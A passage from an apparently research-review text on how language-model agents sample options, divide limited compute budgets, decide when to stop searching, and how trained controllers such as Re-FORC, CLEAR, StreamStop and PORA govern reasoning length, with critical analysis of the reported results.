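Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers made the model more accurate but slightly increased the shortfall, to 12.3 points. Noh and colleagues then trained it on regrouped versions of each question, with target probabilities that added up correctly. This reduced the average mismatch between its answers to regrouped and original questions from 14.8 to 5.8 points without lowering accuracy. These are small models answering questions about pictures, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a large model that is planning.

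### Variety and omissions

A method such as best-of-n depends on how many different acts the model proposes, and differently worded proposals can describe the same act. In almost every support conversation that Vatsa and Eiers collected, the agent wrote messages it had never sent before, yet on new tasks it hardly ever reached a state it hadn't already encountered. Some answers barely vary even in form. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same question five times, it gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Though these answers were probability estimates and not plans, the result also counts against the Bayesian Sampler as an account of this model, because that account bases each estimate on a handful of random imagined cases, so its estimates should vary.

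Suppose a model proposes the same plan in 95% of draws. Ten draws have only a 40% chance of including a different plan, and the agent needs 45 draws to raise that chance to 90%. If the prompt asks for a list of different plans instead, the model can avoid repeating itself, but the plans are no longer independent draws, so sampling guarantees that assume independence don't directly apply.

The support cases provide direct evidence that agents omit options. Qwen3.8-27B failed mostly because it handed the customer to a human while there were still checks to try. Claude Opus 5.5 tended to ask about faults that never occurred before asking about the most common one, which wastes turns but still leads to the right check. Vatsa and Eiers found that success depended on making every check, in almost any order, so a complete list of checks mattered more than how they were ranked.

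The program's list of checks was complete because it came from the company's troubleshooting guide, not from the model. In one experiment, every task included a fault that had never appeared in the training data, but the check for it was still on the list, in last place. With the program in control, Qwen3.8-27B solved nearly all of these tasks on all three attempts, compared with fewer than half on its own.

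### Conditions for merging and sampling

The support workflow comes close to meeting the conditions for safe merging. The list of moves is short, the merged states keep the facts that the decision depends on, and the probabilities come from past cases. A program given only the merged states solves most of the tasks, which is the best evidence that the merging lost little.

An agent that makes up its own categories mid-task has no such check. It can reduce incoherence by asking the model about all the categories in one query, as Andrews and Sarkar did. Dividing separate answers by their total also makes them add up to 1, but doesn't show which answers to trust. Li and colleagues rescaled Jev's separate answers this way, and the rescaled answers still differed by 0.096 on average from the probabilities Jev gave when a single question offered all three labels. Coherent probabilities can also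 be useless, since a model that gave every label a probability of one third would pass all the tests. Even when the probabilities add up correctly, the model may not value a category by the right average, which differs from act to act.

Sampling outcomes from a language model is safe only if the model produces them about as often as they would really occur. The solver that did well with a model's estimates shows that the model's frequencies can be close enough in a simple task. DeLLMa's results are weaker evidence, because GPT-4 did nearly as well with equal probabilities. Sampling options works only if good ones are reasonably likely to appear, and Qwen3.8-27B's early hand-offs show that they may not be, even when the options are written in the agent's prompt. A program can correct such omissions by working through the guide, but only for possibilities the guide covers. If a repair destroyed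 customer data through a side effect nobody had described, that outcome would be missing from the guide and probably from the model's predictions too.

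## How well language-model agents spend a limited budget

An agent with a good list of options must still decide how much computation to spend on each and when to stop. In 2026, researchers tested this by having language models divide one budget among several problems, and by giving them a search tool that had stopped working. The agents gave up too early or continued too long, depending on the task and the budget.

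### Six problems, one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on contests of six problems from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Every contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. The researchers rated difficulty by how much text three reference models wrote when solving a problem, and didn't show the ratings to the models under test. Each correct answer earned one point.

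The budget limited output tokens when models had no tools, and actions that compute something, such as running a program, when they did. Handling files and reasoning in text did not count toward the budget with tools. The researchers measured how much each model used on a contest without a limit, then set the budget at 20% or 80% of that amount.

To estimate the most points a model could have earned within a budget, they also ran each problem alone, five times at each of five allowances ranging from 5% to 80% of what the model naturally used on a whole contest. An "oracle" then searched all 6^6 = 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of these allowances or nothing, and chose the one with the most expected points that fit the budget. For example, suppose the budget is 20%, one hard problem needs all of it, and four other problems are each solved 80% of the time with 5%. The oracle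 gives 5% to each of those four, for an expected 3.2 points, whereas the hard problem could have earned at most one.

The 72 comparisons cover six models, three subjects and two budgets, with and without tools. The oracle scored higher than the model in 71 of them and tied in one. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 points.

| Model and task | Budget | Model's score | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
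| Claude Opus 4.8, mathematics, with tools | 20% (1 action) | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| GPT-5.5, abstract reasoning, no tools | 20% (36 tokens) | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming, no tools | 20% (16,800 tokens) | 1.38 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming, no tools | 80% (67,200 tokens) | 3.06 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming, with tools | 20% (7 actions) | 2.60 | 4.90 |

The top two rows are weak evidence about allocation. Claude Opus 4.8 had almost nothing to allocate because its single action could serve only one problem, so most of its answers must have come from free reasoning. GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six answers, and the required tags and problem labels would have used up much of that. Both models also ran with thinking mode off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had thinking mode on and thousands of tokens to distribute, but still fell well short.

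In four of the 18 comparisons with tools, a model scored lower with a budget of 80% of its natural use than with a budget of 20%. Tencent's Hy-3, for example, dropped from 1.22 to 0.80 in abstract reasoning. An agent with a good stopping rule could have left the extra actions unused.

The long prompt explains little of the gap. When Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, their success rate was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone. General ability didn't predict the size of the gap either, although that comparison covers only five models.

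### How much the oracle proves

The oracle uses the results of 25 earlier runs of each problem, whereas the model has to judge from the problem's wording alone. The gap between them therefore can't be used to predict how much a better agent would gain.

The oracle also benefits from chance. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 50% at every allowance, the highest of five success rates, each measured over five runs, will average 75%. The budget doesn't always let the oracle choose the allowance with the highest measured rate, but its choices still tend towards allowances whose measured rates were high by luck. An agent that allocated its budget perfectly would therefore often score below the oracle, so the count of 71 out of 72 is less impressive than it looks. The larger gaps are harder to explain by chance.

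Some of the reported scores also don't fit the described method. At the 20% budget without tools, the smallest allowance takes a quarter of the budget, so the oracle can give an allowance to at most four problems. Three of its scores there exceed 4, and the highest is 4.30, so either the scores or the description must be wrong.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split, which gives each problem a sixth of the budget. They report in the abstract that the equal split beat three of the six models at the 80% budget without tools, but in the results section they list four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The scoring matters more than this discrepancy, because the equal split gets credit for a problem if any one of the 25 runs solved it within a sixth of the budget. If a model had a 10% chance of solving a problem within that limit on each run,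 the equal split would get full credit for it 93% of the time.

### Where the budget goes

Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both the 20% and 80% budgets. An equal share would be 17% of the output, but the models used 21% to 53% of it on the first problem at the 20% budget, and 17% to 24% at the 80% budget. The problems were in random order, so the models were allocating output according to a problem's position in the list, which was unrelated to how much extra effort on it would help.

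Ten people read the records and classified why a model missed problems that the oracle chose to spend budget on. For each model, the table gives the most common cause and its share of the classified misses.

| Model | 20% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-3 | Spent the budget on other problems (95%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Spent the budget on other problems (66%) | Stopped after partial progress (55%) |
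| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spent the budget on other problems (59%) | Four causes with 25% each |
| GLM-5.2 | Spent the budget on other problems (42%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Started the problem too late (40%) | Started the problem too late (43%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Didn't submit a complete answer in the right format (27%) | Stopped after partial progress (67%) |

When the budget was small, most models stayed too long on some problems and had none of it left for others. Most also abandoned problems when the budget was large, even though they had solved those same problems when given each one alone. Only one person read each record, so the exact shares are uncertain.

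When they had tools, four of the models substantively changed their strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs, while Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never did.

### Two scheduling rules

Wang and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost points with fixed rules for spending the 20% budget. The coverage rule required an agent to spend one action on every problem before spending a second on any. A stricter version also limited the agent to one more check of an unchanged answer after it had covered all six problems. Neither rule used information from the oracle.

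| Model | Subject | Actions available | No rule | Coverage rule | Coverage and checking limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mathematics | 2 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 |
| | Programming | 7 | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| | Abstract reasoning | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | Mathematics | 3 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 |
| | Programming | 7 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 |
| | Abstract reasoning | 2 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
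| Hy-3 | Mathematics | 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| | Programming | 8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| | Abstract reasoning | 2 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

At least one rule raised the score in six of the nine cases, including all three in programming. The researchers think this is because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work on it is worthwhile, while a quick attempt at a mathematics problem shows much less.

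The size of the budgets may be a simpler explanation. The agents had enough actions to try all six problems only in programming. In mathematics and abstract reasoning they had two or three actions, so the coverage rule could only prevent an agent from using more than one on the same problem, and the checking limit could never apply. Any difference between the two rules in those domains must therefore come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

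DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rise from 2.60 to 4.10 in programming is better evidence of waste than the gap between its score and the oracle's, because an agent could follow the coverage rule without knowing anything in advance.

### Searching on after the tool has failed

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) isolated the decision to stop searching. Their agents answered questions that require two facts, using a search tool over ten short paragraphs. They had eight actions, including the final answer. In one condition the tool was broken throughout and returned paragraphs from other questions. In others it worked normally, recovered after one, two or three failures, or broke down at the third result. An agent that always gave up quickly, or one that never gave up, would therefore do badly in some conditions.

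The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one with 32 billion, Search-R1, which was trained to search, and two Claude models. After each result, they asked the model whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. When the tool was broken, the models called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time.

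Without help, the models seldom gave an answer after judging five results in a row useless. The table shows how often each model did so, and the last three columns give the share of correct answers over all six conditions.

| Model | Answered after five useless results | Correct, no help | Correct, rule stated | Correct, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 questions | 19.2% | 20.6% | 23.7% |
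| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 26.3% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 44.8% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 50.9% | 52.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 50.1% | (smaller test) | 59.8% |

Otherwise the agents kept searching until the budget ran out, which counted as a wrong answer. Stopping sooner would have produced more correct answers. For the three smallest models, an answer from memory at that point was right 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 114 of its 284 questions correctly when the software required it to answer.

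Claude Sonnet 5 did better, and was the only model whose unaided stopping depended partly on the evidence. It still used its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where five useless results in a row would have justified stopping. Search-R1 answered in 29 of 165 such cases, but its judgments are hard to interpret because it also labelled most genuine results useless.

An agent that stops more often as it takes more steps may seem to be responding to bad results when it is responding only to the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions made at the same step. The four open models were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to answer when every result so far had looked useless to them than when the latest had looked useless but an earlier one hadn't. That could be sensible, since an agent with some useful evidence has more reason to answer. But in a separate analysis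 of the three smallest models, each further useless result made them no more likely to stop.

### Telling an agent when to stop, and making it stop

The agents may not have known that they should stop, so Zhang and colleagues added a rule to the prompt telling them to answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. With the rule, Llama-3.1-8B was 9 percentage points more likely to answer after an unbroken run of useless results than after a mixed record at the same step, and Qwen3-32B was 8 points more likely. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. In a smaller test, Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed the rule and gained 4.3 points.

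Once the three smallest models were told their budget, they began to answer, but mostly with their last permitted action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled the number of tool calls, without any gain in success. Waiting until the last action does no harm if calls carry no penalty, but these models also waited when each call deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned one point. Under that scoring, answering at the eighth action instead of the sixth loses 0.10 points, more than half of the 0.16 points expected from an answer with a 16% chance of being right.

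The rule worked when the software enforced it by removing every option except answering. Success rose for all the models in the table. The difference between unbroken and mixed records grew to at least 33 percentage points, though enforcement guarantees a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5's success with a broken tool rose from 40% to 51%, but its gain of 2.2 points across all conditions was not statistically significant.

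Telling an agent its budget sometimes produces more correct answers than enforcing a stopping rule. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate to 32.8%, compared with 23.7% under the enforced rule. The advantage of enforcement is that the stopping point doesn't change with the budget. Enforcement takes three to five extra calls per question to get the judgments, unless the software can extract them from the agent's reasoning, which worked for three of the four open models.

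The threshold of five suited these conditions because no tool recovered after more than three failures. When the tool instead recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success in that condition by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. A designer who doesn't know how long failures last faces the same difficulty in choosing the threshold as a house seller does in setting an acceptance price.

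Encouraging agents to stop can also make them stop too soon. When the prompt allowed answers from memory, Qwen3-8B answered before it had seen a single genuine result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool stayed broken, which looks like good judgment. But it also answered before any genuine result on 47% of those where the tool would have recovered after two failures. (Training may achieve more than instructions: in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), penalties for overspending taught agents to adapt their spending to stated budgets.)

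### Longer thinking on harder problems

Reasoning models write more on harder problems, which might indicate that they use computation where it helps most. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that such models show resource rationality even though nothing penalized them for using computation.

Each of the 3,000 problems listed 3 to 16 variables and the results of several trials. In every trial, each variable was 0 or 1, and the outcome was a known logical function, such as AND, of just two of them. The model had to find that pair. It could test each pair in turn against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit.

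DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and two versions of Qwen3-Next mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination when there were many. They shifted less for XOR, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1, and the Qwen models hardly used elimination for it. Another language model classified the strategies, and its labels matched human labels in 86% of a sample of 100.

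Hu and colleagues explain the exception by saying that XOR trials rule out too little for elimination to be worthwhile, but a count of the pairs doesn't support this. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are 1 in some trial. Under AND, an outcome of 1 leaves 28 of the 120 pairs and an outcome of 0 leaves 92. Under XOR, an outcome of 1 leaves 64 and an outcome of 0 leaves 56, so the trial removes about half either way. However, the model needs to remember only eight variables after an outcome of 1 under AND, while after an XOR trial it has to keep track of about 60 pairs. Avoiding elimination may therefore still be sensible for a model that has trouble keeping such a list.

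The change of strategy is some evidence of adaptation. The length of the reasoning grew steadily with the number of variables and trials, but this is much weaker evidence. A simple program that checked every pair would also run longer with 120 pairs than with three, without weighing any trade-offs. Since the models had no budget and no penalty for extra tokens, the experiment couldn't show whether they would stop when further reasoning was no longer worth the extra tokens. The researchers acknowledge that long reasoning may reflect difficulty keeping track of information.

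Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, distinguishes how an agent responds to difficulty from how it allocates further work. He reanalysed existing data from people and six open reasoning models. The main task was a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. The models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

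Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Failed reasoning also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful reasoning of the same length. People and models differed in a similar way on short questions about physical and social situations. In a third task, on relations between items, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. The models' pattern reversed when he combined the data, but each model had made only five to eight errors, so this task provides little evidence either way.

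The models could spend longer on failures than on successes even if they allocated their budgets well. Suppose an agent stops when it finds an answer that passes a reliable check, or after ten steps if it finds none. If each step has a 20% chance of finding one, its successes take 3.8 steps on average and its failures take ten, even if every step was worth taking. People's shorter failures suggest that they sometimes abandon a puzzle when they see little prospect of solving it, which is sensible only if they judge the prospects correctly.

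The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so they allow comparisons between models but not between repeated attempts by the same model. Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token budgets for the same problem and measuring how its accuracy changes. Until someone runs that experiment, longer reasoning on hard problems shows that models respond to difficulty, but not that they use the extra tokens where they help most.

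### Are these agents satisficers, or resource-rational?

Some of this behaviour resembles satisficing. The models in *R³-Bench* worked through problems roughly in the order given, and a satisficer's choice also depends on the order in which it sees its options. But a satisficer stops when it finds something acceptable, whereas many of the models abandoned problems before they had an answer to submit. The agents with the broken search tool behaved more like a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level, which rejects every option without lowering its standard. Simon expected the level to fall after repeated failure. Caplin and colleagues estimated aspiration levels for people, but none of these studies did so for agents, so "satisficer" is at best a loose description of them.

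The main evidence for resource rationality is the change of strategy that Hu and colleagues observed. However, moving a problem to a different place in the list changed how much a model spent on it, although the problem's value stayed the same. This could still be rational if planning how to divide the budget uses up some of it. That may be true for GPT-5.5 with 36 tokens, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro could plan its seven programming actions in free text, and a simple rule still raised its score by 1.5 points. A hidden penalty for switching between problems could also explain the behavior, but Rahnev objects to adjusting such penalties until the theory fits the data.

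A better defence is that resource-rational analysis compares only strategies that an agent can carry out. A model that only partly follows a stopping rule in its prompt may be unable to carry out that rule. The model could then be doing as well as it can, even though the complete agent, which includes the surrounding software, could do better. Bounded optimality applies to the complete program, so by that standard a designer whose software can enforce a better stopping rule should do so.

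All this evidence concerns models available before September 2026. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* used the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol only to label other models' reasoning, and their ability to recognise a stated judgment does not show whether they would act on one of their own.

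## Training and controlling how long an agent thinks

The agents with the broken search tool did better when software stopped them after five useless results, but a person had to choose that number. Several research groups have tried to learn stopping rules instead. Some train the model itself, and others add a small controller that decides how long the model thinks. Each method estimates part of the value of computation.

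### A reward for useful reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. Suppose a model answers question x after writing some reasoning z, which is t tokens long. If the correct answer is y, the reasoning earns

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − λt,

where P is the model's own probability of writing the answer and λ is the price of a token. Reasoning that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 gains log 4, or about 1.39, before the price of its tokens.

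The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the original model was trained on those with above-average rewards. This process was repeated five times. STaR, an earlier method, keeps any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. On questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 171 tokens, compared with 223 under STaR, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 146, compared with 215. Both models were also slightly more accurate than under STaR.

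A model could achieve this by thinking less about every question. To check, De Sabbata and colleagues separated out the questions that the base model could answer without reasoning. The smaller model wrote 50% less on these than on the others when trained with their method, and 34% less when trained with STaR. The larger model wrote 36% less on them under both methods, so it seems to have learned to write less but not to distinguish better between easy and hard questions.

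The reward rises whenever reasoning makes the correct answer more probable, whereas the value of computation is zero if the model would have given that answer anyway. Training only compares pieces of reasoning with one another, so λ determines how strongly it favours the shorter ones. If reasoning also had to outweigh its own length penalty, the chosen λ of 0.1 would be oddly high, because it deducts 14.6 for 146 tokens. The reasoning would have to make the correct answer about two million times more probable to make up for that.

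### Forecasting what more thinking would achieve

*Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) attaches a forecaster to a model without changing the model itself. The forecaster uses the model's internal activations to predict ψ(t), the probability of a correct answer after t more tokens, for every t that is a multiple of 512, up to 8,192. The researchers collected the forecaster's training data by cutting off the model's reasoning on mathematics problems at regular intervals and recording whether the model could answer correctly from each point.

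The decision rule uses Weitzman's reservation value. If t more tokens lead to a correct answer with probability ψ(t), the reservation value g solves ψ(t) · (1 − g) = λt, so

g = 1 − λt / ψ(t).

The controller uses the t that gives the highest g. It continues if this g is greater than R, the estimated reward of the best answer so far, and stops otherwise. When several models are available, it calculates g for each one at that model's price and gives the next block of thinking to the model with the highest g.

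Suppose each block of 512 tokens carries a penalty of 0.02, and the forecast is 0.5 for four blocks and 0.6 for eight. Then g is 0.84 for four blocks and 0.73 for eight, so the controller should continue unless it has an answer with an estimated reward of at least 0.84. Because the forecast covers many blocks, the controller can continue through a stretch that achieves nothing by itself, like the programmer's first check.

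The rule may still overstate the gain from continuing. If the best answer so far is right with probability 0.7, the formula gives a new attempt an expected gain of 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15, before any deduction for the extra computation. The formula assumes that the agent will find out whether the new answer is right. An agent that learned nothing more about either answer would keep the first one and gain nothing. Weitzman's rule also assumes independent options, but one model's attempts at the same problem are likely to share mistakes.

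On four sets of competition and textbook mathematics problems, the method used 26% less compute than fixed cut-offs at the same accuracy with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and 21% less than a rule that stops when the model's confidence drops. Switching among three sizes of Qwen3 reached a peak accuracy 1.7 percentage points above that of the largest model alone, and matched the largest model's accuracy with 10% or 12% less compute (the paper gives both figures).

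### One price for many questions

An operator may have to divide one budget among hundreds of questions. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, choose the number of tokens t_i for each question i to maximize

Σ φ_i(t_i), subject to Σ t_i ≤ B,

where B is the total budget and φ_i(t_i) is the value of thinking about question i for t_i tokens. They assume that this value is zero until the reasoning reaches a threshold length τ_i, then rises steeply, levels off and eventually declines.

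The best division gives each question that receives tokens enough of them that one more would add exactly λ, called the shadow price, which is the same for every question. The delivery firm could divide its minutes by looking only at the next saving, but here the first tokens on any question add nothing. CLEAR therefore also requires the total value of a question's tokens to exceed λ times their number, φ_i(t_i) > λt_i, and otherwise gives the question no tokens.

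Suppose four questions need 200, 300, 400 and 900 tokens, and the budget is 1,000. An equal split gives each question 250 tokens and solves only the first. If a solved question is worth 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.002, the penalties for solving the four questions are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.8. The fourth penalty exceeds the value of a solution, so the operator abandons that question and solves the other three, with 100 tokens left over. CLEAR finds the penalty per token by raising it when the questions still worth solving need more tokens than the budget allows and lowering it when they need fewer.

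Before any reasoning starts, a small language model predicts each question's threshold from the question's wording. Wan and colleagues train this model to predict the length of the main model's solutions, and they use the same curve for every question beyond the threshold. The method therefore ranks questions by predicted length. It doesn't estimate how likely the main model is to succeed or how much each answer matters, and it doesn't revise the allocation when an attempt goes badly.

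The table shows the share of 500 mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly. The last column is an upper limit that uses the true solution lengths.

| Average tokens per question | Equal split | Shortest predicted first | CLEAR | True lengths known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.0% | 14.2% | 14.6% | 19.0% |
| 512 | 12.4% | 15.6% | 16.4% | 21.6% |
| 2,048 | 21.6% | 22.8% | 22.8% | 26.0% |

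Most of the gain at 256 tokens comes from abandoning long questions, and the simpler rule does this almost as well. With a 30-billion-parameter model, CLEAR gained at most 2.4 points over an equal split. At the larger of the two budgets tested on that model, dividing tokens in proportion to predicted length beat CLEAR on all four question mixtures. Abandoning questions makes sense only if the operator cares about the number of correct answers. The coverage rule tested with *R³-Bench* takes the opposite approach.

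### Stopping when the action is settled

An agent may decide what to do long before it stops reasoning. In one shopping task, an agent favoured inspecting a particular hoodie after 224 tokens of reasoning, then considered other options and had returned to the hoodie when it finished at 2,271 tokens. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) describes StreamStop, a system that uses a smaller model to recognize when an agent has reached a decision. This 1.7-billion-parameter model reads the reasoning every 16 tokens, and a small trained network then chooses whether to wait for more text or make the agent act.

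To train it, the researchers recorded complete reasoning and asked the main model what it would do from each earlier point. Let y_k be 1 if the action at checkpoint k matches the action after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. StreamStop maximizes the expected value of

γ^k · y_k,

where k is the checkpoint at which it stops and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.99, waiting for ten more checkpoints multiplies the reward by 0.904. If the present action has an 85% chance of matching, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to at least 94%.

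The researchers tested StreamStop in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation. For γ = 0.99, the table gives success rates, with reasoning tokens per episode in brackets. The last column shows whichever other stopping rule succeeded most often.

| Task and model | Full reasoning | StreamStop | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% (5,945) | 42.8% (3,464) | 39.0% (3,348) |
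| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano | 34.5% (5,374) | 36.3% (3,263) | 36.2% (2,338) |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1% (45,380) | 49.2% (21,665) | 50.1% (12,562) |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1% (10,980) | 46.1% (8,977) | 49.2% (8,596) |

StreamStop has a clear advantage only in the first row, where it used 42% fewer tokens than full reasoning with almost no loss in performance. In every other row, another rule did about as well or better with fewer tokens. In ScienceWorld with Qwen3.8-27B, that rule was a fixed limit. Small differences are weak evidence that one rule is better, because success rates varied by up to about five points between runs and the last column is favoured by reporting the best of several rules.

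An earlier action can also match the model's final action and still be wrong. Suppose full reasoning leads to the right action 70% of the time, and an earlier action matches it 90% of the time. The earlier action could then be right from 60% to 80% of the time, depending on which of the two is right when they differ. StreamStop gets no reward for stopping at an action better than the final one. Because Oh and Lee trained it only on decisions from successful episodes, wrong final actions are less common in its training data, but the data leaves out situations in which the agent is already in trouble.

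The ScienceWorld results suggest that many mismatches are harmless. On recorded decisions at γ = 0.99, a version of StreamStop matched the full-reasoning action about 92% of the time. An episode with full reasoning has about 27 decisions, so if mismatches were independent, only about one episode in ten would have none. Yet the success rate fell by just three points. A controller trained to preserve every action may therefore reason longer than the task requires.

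### Comparing whole episodes

*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how a decision to think longer affects the rest of the task. In its standard setting, an agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 rounds. Before each action, a controller grants it either 128 or 1,024 of them.

During training, the researchers save the agent's situation at some step and complete the task from there twice, once with each allowance. Both runs follow the same policy afterwards. If Y is the final quality of a run and C is all the processing it needed, each pair of runs gives two measurements:

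q = Y_long − Y_short and g = (C_short − C_long) / max(C_short, C_long).

The saving g can be positive even though the long allowance permits more tokens, because careful thought at one step may prevent a mistake that would take many more tokens to repair. The controller learns to predict q and g from what the agent can see. It grants the long allowance if

predicted q + 0.05 · predicted g − p1 · O − p2 · H ≥ 0.

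O measures the share of the remaining budget that the extra tokens would use, scaled down as the end approaches. H measures how many tokens the agent would then lack to give every later round a short allowance, as a share of the whole budget. The coefficients p1 and p2 start at 0.05 and change during training.

With 2,048 tokens and ten rounds left, O is 896/2,048 × 9/10 = 0.39. Choosing the long allowance would leave 1,024 tokens, which is 128 fewer than the 1,152 needed for nine later short allowances, so H is 128/8,192 = 0.016. At the starting prices, the long allowance is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about two percentage points, ignoring any saving in processing.

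Yan and colleagues report leads of up to 32.9 percentage points over other published methods. Most of this has nothing to do with allocation. On the task with the largest lead, the same agent already beat those methods by 29.7 points when it always received the short allowance. The fairer comparison keeps the agent the same:

| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stored as records | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
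| Memory searched by similarity | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory kept as a summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Retail customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

The memory questions come from only five scenarios, and even PORA's largest lead in this table isn't statistically significant. The programming result is more convincing. PORA solved 93 of 126 problems with about 506,000 tokens, while an agent that always thought long solved 92 with about 1,025,000. When the researchers shuffled the training measurements among situations, the controller solved only 83, so the original controller had learned something from the measurements.

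The budget penalties seem to matter less, at least on a set of tasks with everyday apps, where removing them from the formula changed three of 6,245 allowances. Hand-written rules also restrict the controller on these tasks. For instance, they permit at most six long allowances for ordinary steps.

### What each objective leaves out

The savings reported for these methods can't be ranked against one another. Re-FORC, CLEAR and PORA all include problems from the same mathematics benchmark, but their tests use different models and budgets, and PORA only decides whether to revise a finished draft. None of the researchers ran another of these methods as a baseline. Their objectives are easier to compare:

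| Method | Benefit it estimates | Cost it counts | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metareasoning reward | Rise in the log-probability of the correct answer | Tokens of reasoning | Ignored |
| Re-FORC | Chance of improving on the best answer so far | Tokens, at each model's price | More thinking about the same question |
| CLEAR | An assumed curve beyond a predicted length | Tokens that other questions could use | Ignored |
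| StreamStop | Chance of matching the action after full reasoning | A discount for every 16 tokens | Ignored |
| PORA | Change in the quality of the completed task | All later processing, and pressure on the budget | Included |

None of the objectives counts the controller's own computation. This omission hardly matters for Re-FORC, whose forecaster reuses activations that the main model has already computed. PORA's controller needs a separate text encoder, which accounted for under 4% of the tokens processed in the app tasks. StreamStop's published token counts exclude the smaller model's work. In the Gemini test, they also exclude the rest of the plan, which the researchers generated and then cut. An operator could achieve the reported saving in that test only if the provider let it cancel generation midway.

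Counting only reasoning tokens also overstates the money saved. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses a budget that covers input and output tokens across all calls, weighted by price. For GPT-5.4 Mini, an input token costs a sixth as much as an output token, so a step in which an agent reads 6,000 tokens and writes 700 tokens of reasoning costs as much as 1,700 output tokens. Cutting the reasoning by 42% reduces that cost by only 17%.

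Longer thinking may also help because the model comes up with an option it hadn't considered. Re-FORC and PORA capture this indirectly, since their training data record how well the model did after more thinking, whether or not it found a new option. StreamStop can credit a new option only if the model still prefers it at the end of its reasoning. All five methods control only how much the model thinks, and none estimates separately whether the agent should look for new options or examine the ones it has.

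### Unfamiliar tasks

A forecast is useful only if the new task resembles the training data. In the Re-FORC example, if the true chance of success were 0.1 instead of 0.5, g should be 0.2. If the forecaster still gave 0.84, the controller would keep making attempts that usually fail. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that their forecaster is sometimes overconfident in this way. They trained it on mathematics and tested it on nothing else.

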